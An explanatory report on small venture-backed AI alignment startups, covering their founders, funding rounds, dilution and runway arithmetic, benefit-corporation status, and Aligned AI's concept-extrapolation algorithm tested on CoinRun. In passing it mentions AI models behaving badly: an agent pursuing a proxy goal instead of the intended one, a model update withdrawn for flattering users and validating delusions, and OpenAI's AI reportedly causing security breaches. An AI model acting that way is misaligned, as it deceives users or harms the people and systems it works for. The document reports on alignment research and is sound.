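# Small venture-backed AI alignment startups and how they looked for customers

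## What alignment startups are and why researchers founded them

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Large AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of this work, as do universities and charities. Since about 2022, some small companies have also tried to make a business of it. Here, an alignment startup means a for-profit company that was founded mainly to do alignment research, or research into how AI models work internally, and that funds this research by selling shares. Most raised money before they had anything to sell, so they began their research before they looked for customers.

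These startups are very small. Guide Labs has nine staff, according to *Guide Labs*, a profile by Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that backed it, and Tilde Research has ten, according to Built In's *Tilde*. They work on the same questions as organisations many times their size. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what the field does not yet know, has co-authors from the startups Goodfire and Leap Laboratories as well as from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT.

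### The terms

Aligned AI, the oldest of the four companies covered here in detail, describes its alignment work as getting AI to do more of what it should and less of what it shouldn't, in the London Futurists podcast interview *Aligning AI before it's too late, with Rebecca Gorman*. A developer may want a chatbot that helps people but end up with one that flatters them. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, mentions a major model update that had to be withdrawn after the model began validating delusions.

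Goal misgeneralisation is an alignment failure in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but is not the intended one, then competently pursues that goal in other settings. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent should collect a coin. If the coin is always at the far right of the level during training, the agent can learn to run right. When experimenters move the coin, the agent runs past it while still dodging the obstacles. Aligned AI became known for its work on CoinRun, as *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough* (Kahn, 2023) reported.

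Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. Adebayo's example is an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a language model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The model gave nearly perfect turn-by-turn directions, but when the researchers reconstructed its implicit street map, they found streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. The directions alone would not have revealed this, which is the usual argument for studying a model's internals.

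One widely used tool for looking inside a language model is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret directly. Researchers train a small network to convert that list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original from it. Each entry in the longer list is a "feature", and people try to name it by checking which texts activate it. A well-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes this training method but finds that a close relative, the transcoder, which predicts a component's output from its input, yields features that are easier to interpret.

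Steering means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering such a feature while the model runs. Tilde used it for a company that wanted a language model to write software tests without regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text) but could not make it do so by rewording the prompts. *Sam Marks’s Shortform* says this might be the first use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice rather than one devised for research.

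### Four companies

| Company | Founders | Year | Place | Opening research idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | Rebecca Gorman, Stuart Armstrong | 2022 | Oxford | Concept extrapolation: extending a goal correctly from training data to new situations |
| Guide Labs | Julius Adebayo, Aya Ismail | 2023 | San Francisco | Language models built from the start around concepts a person can read |
| Tilde Research | — | 2024 | Palo Alto | Applied interpretability: reading and controlling a model's internal features |
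| Softmax | Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein, David Bloomin | 2025 (public launch) | San Francisco | Organic alignment: agents that learn to share goals and take roles in a group |

Armstrong had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*. Fortune (2023) reported that he was already working on how to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe when he met Gorman, who was living in San Francisco. Adebayo and his colleagues had spent years publishing evidence that popular methods for explaining trained models mislead their users, and concluded that someone should build a different kind of model.

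Softmax has the least academic founders. Its *Who we are* lists Shear as the founder of the video-streaming site Twitch and "extremely interim CEO at OpenAI", and Bloomin as an engineer with two decades at Google, Facebook and Asana. Goldstein, who co-founded the travel site Hipmunk and then joined a biology laboratory at Tufts, is now "Founder Emeritus" and a board member. The founders complained that the large labs treat alignment as control from above, when ants, cells and human teams achieve it among peers.

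Only some of these starting points imply a customer. The launch pitch in Y Combinator's *Guide Labs* (2024) named medicine, lending and drug discovery as fields where experts need to know why a model gave its answer. On Built In, Tilde opens its description of itself by calling interpretability the most important problem in the world, which is a reason to do the research but does not identify who would pay for it.

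### Why a company and not a charity

Aligned AI's founders had to explain almost at once why they had started a company, because many of their first readers belonged to a community used to funding AI safety through donations. Gorman's explanation drew on conversations with Armstrong before the company existed. She would ask him how alignment research would get into the AI systems that people were building, and he would say that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build it in. She would reply, "But what about everybody else?" They founded Aligned AI to reach those other developers.

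The argument for founding a company is that it can distribute alignment methods more widely than a charity. It has salespeople, support staff and a reason to keep seeking users, whereas a charity can publish a method and hope that others use it. In *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, Armstrong (2022) wanted alignment to be used in algorithms throughout the world before anyone developed artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). He proposed to start by selling "alignment as a service" for more limited systems. He claimed that the technique "scales down as well as up", because ordinary firms also want an algorithm that becomes cautious and asks for guidance when a situation is ambiguous. In a public Q&A that March, he listed both creating and distributing solutions among the company's core beliefs.

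Gorman's second reason was about staffing. Many able people in that community were "earning to give", taking well-paid jobs so they could donate much of their salary. An alignment company that paid well could offer them both a high salary and the chance to work on alignment.

AE Studio, a consulting business that also does alignment research, has argued for alignment startups in general. Most alignment researchers it surveyed thought the field was not on track to succeed, so it thinks more attempts of more kinds are worth making. Its first argument for startups is that investors can put in sums that donors would not, since they hope to get them back many times over, and may pay for speculative experiments that existing organisations avoid. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* gives this some support, announcing a single round of $150 million from backers including B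 Capital and Menlo Ventures, which buy shares rather than make grants. A large round is evidence that investors expect a return from interpretability, but whether the money advances alignment depends on what the company later finds it can sell.

AE Studio also argues that startups get faster feedback. Alignment is so large a problem that a researcher can work on it for years without knowing whether any of the work helps, while a company can sell a solution to a smaller problem and learn from customers within months whether it works for them. AE Studio concedes in a footnote that customers report how a product seems to them, which is only indirect evidence of whether it makes AI safer. That gap is small for a tool that stops a model from writing regular expressions, because the buyer can check the output, but it could be large for a method meant to keep a much more capable system on the right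 goal.

The third benefit builds up over time. Teams that have finished one project together can start another more easily, and founders and early employees who do well have money to invest or donate and the technical knowledge to choose where it goes. Startups also have jobs for engineers who want to work on safety but don't want to become researchers.

The case for alignment startups depends on AE Studio's prediction that buyers will most want reliable, aligned systems, so companies that contribute to alignment will be able to charge for it. If that is right, the work that earns a profit will often be the work that advances alignment research. If buyers mostly want cheaper or more capable systems, a startup has to sell them those and do its alignment work on the side. AE Studio had a financial interest in the prediction, since it hoped to launch its own alignment startup and invited investors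 to get in touch about deals.

### Objections and replies

Aligned AI had said it might market its work to, among others, technology companies that had to meet regulations on fairness and robustness. Someone asked Gorman why companies would still buy it if governments did not regulate.

Gorman answered with an analogy to computer-aided design, the software that engineers use to plan skyscrapers and bridges. She said engineers would want it even if no building code required it, because they don't want their bridges to collapse. Companies similarly want to avoid the public-relations costs and legal settlements that follow when an AI system misbehaves. She added that Aligned AI was still working out the engineering principles and would develop the software later.

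The analogy works for failures that harm the buyer, such as a biased hiring tool that leads to a lawsuit. It works less well for the danger that brought the founders into the field. A firm pays for its own collapsed bridge, but it would bear almost none of the harm if its AI system slightly increased a risk shared by all of humanity, so it has little reason of its own to spend money on reducing that risk. Regulation is the usual remedy when harm falls mostly on others. Gorman's reply therefore supports a market for some alignment products, probably the more modest ones.

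One reader of Armstrong's announcement asked what it would cost to have a 20-billion-parameter language model aligned, and Armstrong referred the question to Gorman. Another suspected that selling alignment would be as hard as the research. This reader advised bundling it with services that companies already bought, such as checks for bias and privacy, and hiring persuasive people. The founders said they would think about it.

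A third asked how anyone could tell that the problem was solved. Armstrong compared this to NASA's position before the moon landing, when engineers had tested the parts, understood the physics and tried hard to find what could go wrong, so they thought success was likely. That standard is sensible for researchers but would be awkward for a sales team, because the customer has to take most of it on trust.

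A commenter on AE Studio's argument had watched several purpose-driven companies fail because of mismatches between the founders' personal goals, a business plan left for later and the board's duties to investors. AE Studio's side agreed that most startups fail but replied that the biggest opportunities are often the least likely to succeed. The commenter objected that expected value is the probability of success multiplied by the size of the payoff, so a lower probability is worse for any given payoff. The commenter added that founders tend to copy the risk appetite of investors, who, unlike founders, hold many companies at once.

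If each startup had a 4 per cent chance of a large success, and their fates were independent, an investor with shares in fifty of them would have about an 87 per cent chance of owning at least one winner, while each founder would still have only a 4 per cent chance. To address this, AE Studio proposed a trust through which alignment startups would hold small stakes in one another, so that one great success would reward them all. Anyone who cares mainly about solving alignment should arguably judge the startups as a group, as the investor does, because it doesn't matter which company solves it. But the fifty startups would have to pursue different ideas, and AE Studio was unsure whether venture funding would encourage that or push founders towards the same fashionable ones.

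A startup's failure also does more harm if its research disappears with it. One commenter, who worked at an AI startup, thought the most likely good outcome for an alignment startup was a sale to a large AI developer desperate for alignment expertise, perhaps within three to five years. He noted that this was a reason not to publish everything the researchers found. If findings were withheld, the people Gorman called "everybody else" would again have to wait for the large labs.

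The commenter who raised directors' duties wanted every such company to become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated purpose alongside shareholders' interests. AE Studio agreed but used the term "B corps", and the commenter pointed out that B Corp is a private certification that does not change directors' duties. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes the company of that name as a benefit corporation.

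AE Studio took most seriously the objection that pressure to sell could pull a company away from useful safety work. The company may produce methods that work on today's models but fail on stronger ones, or it may gradually shift to making AI more capable while still advertising its work as safety. AE Studio replied that researchers can test whether methods keep working as models grow, and that a few startups add almost nothing to the enormous effort already going into capabilities. One co-author guessed that when safety-minded people hold back for fear of helping capabilities, they slow capabilities by at most 5 per cent and roughly halve progress on safety. He offered these figures as personal estimates, not measurements, and they are of little use in judging the effect of a startup that becomes large.

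AE Studio's broader answer was that charities and governments also bend to the people they depend on, so it matters a great deal who those people are. It wanted investors patient enough to back long, risky research, and a few already existed. David Langer, whose fund Lionheart Ventures backs AI companies, commented on AE Studio's argument before it was published and sits on Softmax's board. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's Series A round, backed the London startup in November 2026. Sequent, which raised $2.2 million, makes software that searches for mathematical proofs that a program obeys its safety rules.

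## How investors fund these companies before they have customers

An investor in an alignment startup buys shares in a company that at first has no revenue and often no finished product. It has some researchers, perhaps a patent application, and a small chance of becoming worth billions.

### What the money buys

Before a startup has customers, investors can check its team more easily than anything else. When Goodfire raised its first round, Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, described the three founders mainly by their past work. Eric Ho had founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company, and Dan Balsam had been its founding engineer. Tom McGrath had started DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. The venture firm Work-Bench had known Ho for more than eight years and had also backed RippleMatch, according to its post *Goodfire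 Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*. An investor who backs the same founder again is partly betting that the founder will find something to sell even if the first idea fails. Guide Labs instead had an academic record to offer, which by its own count includes more than two dozen papers at leading machine-learning venues and over 20 years of combined work on making AI interpretable and reliable.

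A startup's team has some resale value because a larger company may buy the startup mainly to hire its researchers. But the researchers are free to leave, and shareholders then lose most of what they paid for, whereas a patent stays with the company. When Kahn reported Aligned AI's fundraising in September 2023, the company had applied for a patent on ACE, the algorithm behind its CoinRun result. If a patent office grants such an application and others want to use the method, the owner can charge them for it, and investors may recover some money by selling the patent even if the company closes. *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work* (Metz, 2024) reported that Synth Labs planned to release some of its alignment software as open source. Free code can attract users and staff, but competitors can use it too.

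Investors pay mostly for the chance of a very large outcome. Nnamdi Iregbulem of Lightspeed Venture Partners, which led Goodfire's first round, expected its tools to become a "fundamental primitive" of AI development, a basic component that other developers build on. Ian Hogarth of the venture firm Plural backed Conjecture, Connor Leahy's alignment startup, for much the same reason AE Studio gave. Plural expects people to prefer aligned models, which would make alignment a key feature of advanced AI.

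Hogarth's argument makes it likely that someone will earn money from alignment, but not that a startup will. The companies that build the largest models could develop the feature themselves or buy it. In summer 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, leaders including Sam Altman spoke with Goodfire several times. OpenAI explored acquiring the startup for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. By mid-November, Goodfire was one of four outside organisations carrying out assessments inside OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Investors earn nothing from acquisition talks alone, but these talks are the best evidence so far that a price of that size is possible.

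### The known rounds

Goodfire has been the most open about its funding, announcing three rounds in eighteen months that total $207 million, about 280 times what Aligned AI raised from its angels. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists the investors in the second round, which SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) dates to April 2025. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026) dates the third to 5 February 2026. Guide Labs says it raised $9.3 million in its seed round, which press reports shorten to $9 million.

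Tilde's figure is less certain. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates* reports an $8 million seed round led by Khosla Ventures, with Forgepoint Capital, Bain Capital Ventures, some smaller funds and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic also investing. Distill Intelligence is a news tracker, and under the same heading it includes stories about a Latvian language-technology company also called Tilde, though the description of the round fits the American company. Simplify's *Tilde Research*, a recruitment profile, also names Khosla and backers from OpenAI and Anthropic but gives no total. Neither source is an announcement by Tilde or Khosla.

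Softmax has not disclosed how much it raised, but it was probably previously called Stem AI, for which the data firm PitchBook recorded a $41 million seed round in 2024. The round included money from Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's largest venture firms. Gutelle (2024), in *Former Twitch CEO Emmett Shear has a new AI startup*, described Stem AI as a largely secret company founded by Shear and Adam Goldstein, two of Softmax's founders. ARPU's *Ex-Twitch CEO Emmett Shear Launches AI Startup Backed by a16z* quotes Stem AI's trademark application, which covers software for AI capable of "understanding, cooperating with, and aligning with" human behaviour and ethics. Softmax has the same purpose. An unsigned profile, YesPress' *Emmett Shear*, names Andreessen Horowitz, Lionheart Ventures and Plural as Softmax's backers. Plural's *Softmax* and the Lionheart Ventures website confirm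 the last two by including Softmax in their portfolios.

| Company | Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead, or named investors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | Angel | Reported September 2023 | $730,000 | $24 million | Undisclosed | Kahn |
| Synth Labs | Seed | Reported February 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | M12 (Microsoft's venture fund) and First Spark Ventures (Eric Schmidt's) | Metz |
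| Goodfire | Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Undisclosed | Lightspeed Venture Partners (lead) | Deng |
| Softmax | Seed, apparently as Stem AI | 2024 | Undisclosed; $41 million reported for Stem AI | Undisclosed | Andreessen Horowitz in Stem AI | Gutelle |
| Softmax | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Plural and Lionheart Ventures | Plural, Lionheart Ventures |
| Goodfire | Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Undisclosed | Menlo Ventures (lead) | Goodfire |
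| Guide Labs | Seed | By September 2025 | $9.3 million | Undisclosed | Initialized Capital (lead) | Guide Labs |
| Tilde Research | Seed | Undisclosed | $8 million, reported | Undisclosed | Khosla Ventures (lead) | Distill Intelligence |
| Goodfire | Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | B Capital (lead) | Goodfire |
| Conjecture | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Plural | Plural |

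### What an early stake has to become

Aligned AI's angel investors paid $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million, so they bought about 3 per cent of the company, whether or not the valuation includes their money.

Early investors expect most of their companies to fail, so they look for ones that could return perhaps 100 times the investment. For these angels, that return would be $73 million. If they still owned 3.04 per cent when they sold, the company would have to be worth $2.4 billion, nearly twice Goodfire's valuation in February 2026.

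In practice they would own less by then, because of dilution. Each time a company issues new shares to raise money, the earlier shareholders own a smaller fraction of it. If each later round sells a fraction *d* of the company to new investors, then after *n* rounds the angels keep (1 − *d*)ⁿ of their original percentage, and the company they need is larger:

needed value = target multiple × entry valuation ÷ (1 − *d*)ⁿ

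If Aligned AI sold 20 per cent of itself in each of two more rounds, the angels' stake would fall from 3.04 to 1.95 per cent, and the company would have to be worth $3.75 billion for them to make 100 times their money. After four such rounds, it would have to be worth about $5.9 billion. The required value depends on the valuation at which the angels invested, not on how much they invested. A higher valuation lets the founders keep more of their company, but the company must then grow to be worth more to give investors the same return.

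An investor who will get back either 100 times the money or nothing needs a 1 per cent chance of success to break even on average. But the same money invested at 7 per cent a year would roughly double in ten years, so over that period the startup is the better investment only if its chance of success is above about 2 per cent. Nobody can tell from a result on a video game whether a company's chance of being worth billions is 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent, which is partly why investors give so much weight to the founders' records.

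A sale of Goodfire at $5 billion would bring its seed investors roughly $700 million, or 100 times the $7 million they invested, and its Series B investors four times their money. The seed valuation is undisclosed, so this estimate assumes that the seed investors bought 20 per cent of the company and the Series A investors another 20 per cent. The Series B investors bought about 12 per cent, if the $1.25 billion valuation includes the new money. That would leave the seed investors with about 14 per cent.

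Founders and investors gain less from a small success. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If a company that had raised $9.3 million on those terms sold for $10 million, the investors would get their money back with no profit, and the founders and staff would share the remaining $700,000 after years of work.

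### How long the money lasts

Guide Labs' $9.3 million seed round can also illustrate runway, the time a company can operate on its cash. Guide Labs does not publish its costs, so this estimate is based on assumed costs of $300,000 a year for each of 12 staff, including taxes and overheads, and $1 million a year for compute. Staff would cost $3.6 million a year, bringing the total to $4.6 million. At that rate the money would last about two years, though small changes to the assumptions would make a large difference.

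| Assumptions | Net spending per year | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| 12 staff, $1 million for compute | $4.6 million | 24 months |
| 9 staff, $1 million for compute | $3.7 million | 30 months |
| 12 staff, $3 million for compute | $6.6 million | 17 months |
| 12 staff, $1 million for compute, $1 million of revenue | $3.6 million | 31 months |

Compute matters most to a company that trains its own models, as Guide Labs does. Revenue of $1 million a year would make the company's funding last seven months longer if it started immediately and cost nothing to earn, but the company would need $4.6 million a year to stop depending on investors.

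The founders can't spend all 24 months on research. If raising the next round takes six months, they need something to show by month 18. New investors will pay a higher price only if the company looks more valuable than it did last time. A research result might persuade them, but nobody can schedule one, and an investor from outside the field will struggle to judge it. A paying customer is easier to understand. A founder might have to choose between a two-year study of whether a method will still work on much stronger models and a six-month project to build a tool for today's models. The founder has a financial reason to choose the tool, even if everyone at the company thinks the study matters more.

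Goodfire described a product for developers as early as its seed announcement. It planned to spend its Series A money on research and on Ember, a platform it was developing with customers. The Series A announcement included praise from a co-founder of the Arc Institute, which had used Goodfire's tools on a DNA model. By the Series B, Goodfire counted the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners.

Raising more money gives a company more time, but it usually comes with a higher valuation. At the assumed spending of $4.6 million a year, Goodfire's $150 million would last more than 32 years. But its investors expect it to grow, and those who bought in at a $1.25 billion valuation need it to be worth $12.5 billion for a tenfold return, before any dilution. The company is therefore under pressure to sell something even when it is in no danger of running out of cash.

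Aligned AI's angel round was small. At $300,000 per person per year, it would pay for fewer than two and a half years of one person's work, though salaries are lower in Oxford than in San Francisco. Gorman told EnSpire Oxford that she had also relied on bootstrapping, which means funding a company with the founders' own money and its revenue. She found fewer funders in Oxfordshire than in London or Silicon Valley.

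Softmax may have more time than Guide Labs or Aligned AI. It lists 23 founders and staff, and on the same assumptions, they and their compute would cost $7.9 million a year. If Stem AI's $41 million is Softmax's, it would last just over five years. According to TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025), Shear said the company had no business model yet and compared it to early drug research, in which scientists have to discover something before anyone can sell it. He also thought product pressure left the large AI labs too little time for this kind of work.

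The comparison with drugs is only partly reassuring for an investor. A drug company's backers can wait for the results of each clinical trial before investing more, and large pharmaceutical firms regularly buy drugs that do well. Alignment research has no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial, so Softmax's investors will have much less evidence when they decide whether to keep funding the company.

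### Public benefit corporations and sympathetic directors

Founders who worry about commercial pressure can write a purpose into the company's legal form. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, and Deng says its purpose is to advance humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems. In Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' interests, the company's stated purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct.

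Being a public benefit corporation matters most when somebody wants to buy the company. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation decide to sell it for cash, they must generally seek the best price for shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to take a lower offer from a buyer who would keep the research open. If Goodfire is a Delaware company and OpenAI had made a formal bid for it, Goodfire's directors could have considered whether other developers would still be able to use its tools, even at some cost to shareholders.

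They would not have been obliged to refuse. Delaware law gives the directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance. Only shareholders, not users or the public, can sue them over it, and those suing generally need at least 2 per cent of the shares between them. Shareholders also elect the directors and can vote to give up the company's public benefit status. The legal form doesn't bring in any money either, so it would not make 24 months of cash last longer.

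The label "benefit corporation" is harder to interpret for Aligned AI, because English law has no company form of that name. An English company's constitution can include purposes other than benefiting its members, and its directors must then pursue them, so the effect would depend on the wording of Aligned AI's constitution.

A sympathetic investor on the board can help in more practical ways. David Langer of Lionheart, a director of Softmax, could argue against dropping slow research for a quick product and introduce Shear to other investors willing to wait. But a director normally has one vote, and Langer can't make anyone else put in more money. He also answers to his own investors.

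### Safety-minded funds and ordinary ones

Lionheart is a San Francisco fund, founded in 2019, that makes small early investments in AI and mental health. Gilion's directory entry *Lionheart Ventures* says the firm looks for ethical founders whose technology could affect humanity on a large scale, "while generating attractive returns for investors". Unlike a charity, Lionheart has to seek returns. Its managers can choose a safety company over an equally promising advertising company, and they may understand the research well enough to see promise that others miss. But they cannot keep choosing companies that lose money, because the fund's investors would stop supplying capital.

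Gilion's entry also lists Anthropic among Lionheart's holdings. Anthropic does a great deal of safety research and also builds some of the most capable AI models. A fund that picks founders for their ethics may therefore make much of its money from a company that speeds up AI, the result critics of alignment startups fear.

Juniper Ventures and Mythos Ventures, two other funds with an interest in AI safety, joined Goodfire's seed round. Juniper invested again in the Series B. Mythos is not named as an investor in either later round, though neither announcement gives a full list. General venture firms led every round whose lead is known. The lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms and often takes a board seat, so the safety-minded funds probably had limited influence over what the founders had to promise.

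AI developers also invest in these startups. Microsoft's venture fund backed Synth Labs, and Anthropic joined Goodfire's Series A. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that mechanistic interpretability was among the best bets for turning neural networks into systems that people can understand and steer. Unlike an ordinary fund, a developer can benefit from such research even if its shares never pay off, provided that the results remain available to it. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Anthropic would have made a large profit on its shares, but one of its main competitors would have owned the research.

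## Licensing an algorithm: Aligned AI and concept extrapolation

Aligned AI's main asset was ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. It was meant to help an AI system extend a goal correctly from its training data to situations the data did not cover. Other companies could license such an algorithm and add it to their own AI systems, so a startup could reach many developers without paying to train a large model.

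### The 2022 thesis

The founders at first called their subject "value extrapolation". Soon after the launch, Armstrong described solving it as "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment".

Concept extrapolation seems necessary for alignment because nobody can list every situation a powerful AI will meet, or define a word like "suffering" precisely enough to cover them all, so the AI will have to extend whatever instructions or examples developers provide. It seems almost sufficient because an AI that did this well could work from quite rough instructions. In the first part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), Armstrong gives the example of Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, who can follow an order to throw the ring into the fires of Mount Doom without being warned not to rename his house "Mount Doom" and use the fireplace.

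The founders' public Q&A, *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, gives an example closer to machine learning. Someone shows an AI videos of happy people, hoping to teach it that people should be happy. The AI might conclude that it should make people happy, or that it should make more videos of happy people, and the second goal fits the training data better. The founders wanted an AI that would consider both goals and pursue both, because that is safer than only making videos.

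One reader of *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* asked whether solving value extrapolation meant more than producing an AI whose actions turn out well. If it doesn't, the thesis is true almost by definition and is no reason to think that alignment is easier in this form. Armstrong answered that confidence should come from the algorithm's behaviour, its inner workings, and theorems about those workings. He still held the thesis in 2026, but conceded that grouping so many alignment failures into one problem was a judgement call, and that the best way to check it was to attempt the project.

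Another reader thought the idea was the same as coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Armstrong replied that the older proposal targets the values of an idealised person who knows more and has more self-control. His own approach carries concepts from one model of the world to another and can start without any psychology, so he could try it on a video game.

Someone in the Q&A imagined people training an AI in an empty room with a chessboard. The AI learns exactly which rooms with chessboards they prefer, then leaves the room and encounters many things they never mentioned. They can't review everything it finds, and they think they have already taught it what matters. The reply was that an AI aware of how fragile human values are would behave much more cautiously. The questioner then asked how long such an AI should wait, since it could always be missing another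 value. A customer would face a milder version of this problem, because a product that keeps stopping to ask for guidance isn't very useful.

### Why the CoinRun agent runs right

The CoinRun test that Aligned AI used comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In its training levels, the coin is always against the right-hand wall, and the agent earns a reward only for reaching the coin.

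Let R be the intended reward, for getting the coin, and R′ a different reward, for reaching the right-hand end. The two are equal in the training levels, so an agent that maximises one also maximises the other. Training on ten times as many levels of the same kind would not separate them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe goal misgeneralisation as the agent behaving like a maximiser of R′ in both the training and the test levels, which maximises R only in training. They think AI systems tend to settle on the simplest goal that fits the data, and running right is simpler than recognising a coin and working out how to get to it.

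More varied training fixes the problem in this game. In the 2021 experiments, the more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the less often the agent ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin scattered over only the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could go on to find coins anywhere.

Any company selling ACE would have to compete with this easy fix. A developer who already suspects that "coin" and "right-hand end" have become confused can move some coins. ACE is more useful when the developer has not thought of the confusion, or when varied examples are expensive or dangerous to collect.

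### How ACE works

In the CoinRun experiment, Aligned AI's researchers used ACE in five steps:

1. They trained an agent on ordinary levels and recorded which situations brought a reward. Each record contained the last two images from the game and a code for the agent's action.
2. The agent explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right and received no information about rewards. The researchers saved the first 50 time-steps of each level, or up to 2,500 steps in all.
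3. ACE compared the new records with the old ones and produced two candidate goals that fitted the training data.
4. A person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the one that showed the right goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time-steps in the new kind of level, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The company kept the workings of step 3 to itself, but the CoinRun paper places ACE in a family of methods that use "diversification". DivDis, a published method by Lee, Yao and Finn, belongs to the same family. It trains one network with several outputs, each of which makes its own prediction, and tries to minimise a sum of this kind:

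total penalty = errors on the training data + λ × overlap between the outputs' predictions on new data

The first term makes every output fit the training data. The second, weighted by λ, pushes the outputs to differ on new, unlabelled data. In CoinRun, one output might predict a reward whenever the agent reaches the right-hand wall, and the other whenever it reaches the coin. These predictions match throughout training but differ when the coin is in the middle of a level.

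Kahn described a more automatic procedure, in which ACE forms two hypotheses, tests which better explains the new data, and repeats this until it finds a goal that fits. But unlabelled data can only show that the two goals differ. A picture of a coin in the middle of a level is equally consistent with a game that rewards collecting coins and one that rewards reaching the wall, so choosing between them requires other information. In this experiment, a person made the choice. The researchers expected later versions of the agent to choose for themselves, which would require another source of information about what people want.

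### The 2023 result

Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions.

| Agent | What it had to work with | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Random moves, all of them rightwards | 55.50% |
| Standard | The training levels | 59.13% |
| "Prudent" ACE | 50 unlabelled levels as well; it pursued the average of the two candidate goals | 65.42% |
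| ACE | The same, plus a person's choice between the candidates | 71.70% |

Kahn called 59 per cent the previous best. That score came from a standard agent that Aligned AI had trained in-house, following the 2021 method. The agent beat the random rightward moves by less than four percentage points. It was probably a little better at avoiding monsters and lava, and took the coin when it happened to be on the way.

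ACE scored 12.6 points higher than the standard agent, and half of that gain came from the person's choice. This is hardly a flaw in the product, because giving one answer takes almost no effort and Armstrong had always wanted AI that asks for guidance. But Aligned AI should have mentioned the person's help in its press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, which announced that ACE "figures out to go for the coin", just as a human would.

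The ACE agent also practiced for 100,000 steps in levels of the new kind, which the standard agent did not. This was far less than the 200 million steps of the original training, but it could have slightly improved the agent's skill as well as its goal. A fairer comparison would have given the standard agent the same practice while still rewarding it for running to the right.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the goal itself had changed. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin behind it. In another, monsters stood between the start and the far end. The standard agent stayed on the left, while the ACE agent went straight for the coin, which it could reach before the monsters got to it.

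### From a game to robots and cars

Gorman told Kahn that ACE might help a robot that had learned to pick up one cup in a simulator to pick up other cups, in other rooms and different light. In the press release, she looked forward to cars driving from San Francisco to Phoenix on streets they had never seen, and called the benchmark "the linchpin" of such visions.

The experiment supports only the claim that software can find two goals without anyone having described either, when both fit the training data equally well and new situations clearly separate them. In CoinRun, only the coin's position changed, while the controls, hazards and graphics style stayed the same. On an unfamiliar street, dozens of things change at once, and there may be hundreds of ways to extend a goal.

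The main difficulty is that the right goal has to be among the candidates, and the person has to be able to recognise it. The number of candidates matters less, because if each answer from a person rules out half of them, ten answers are enough to choose among about a thousand. It is easy to recognise a picture of a coin, but much harder to judge from a few pictures whether a car has learned the right rule for when it may cross a solid line to pass a cyclist.

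A car also can't gather its unlabelled examples as safely as the CoinRun agent did. Kahn cited the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and reported that the training data had shown pedestrians only at crosswalks. To avoid hitting her, the car would have needed to extend the concept of a pedestrian correctly the first time it encountered someone crossing elsewhere. Armstrong said he had seen good progress with half of the 50 examples and wanted to reduce that number to zero.

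Kahn also reported that ACE had done well on a test for detecting toxic language. Armstrong later mentioned a test on photographs in which all the tanks appeared under cloudy skies. A classifier could learn to detect dark images instead of tanks, but ACE separated the two features. In the second part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) warned that a good image model could now pass the same test just because it had seen enough tanks in all weathers. In his view, such a model would pass because added training data had made the situation familiar.

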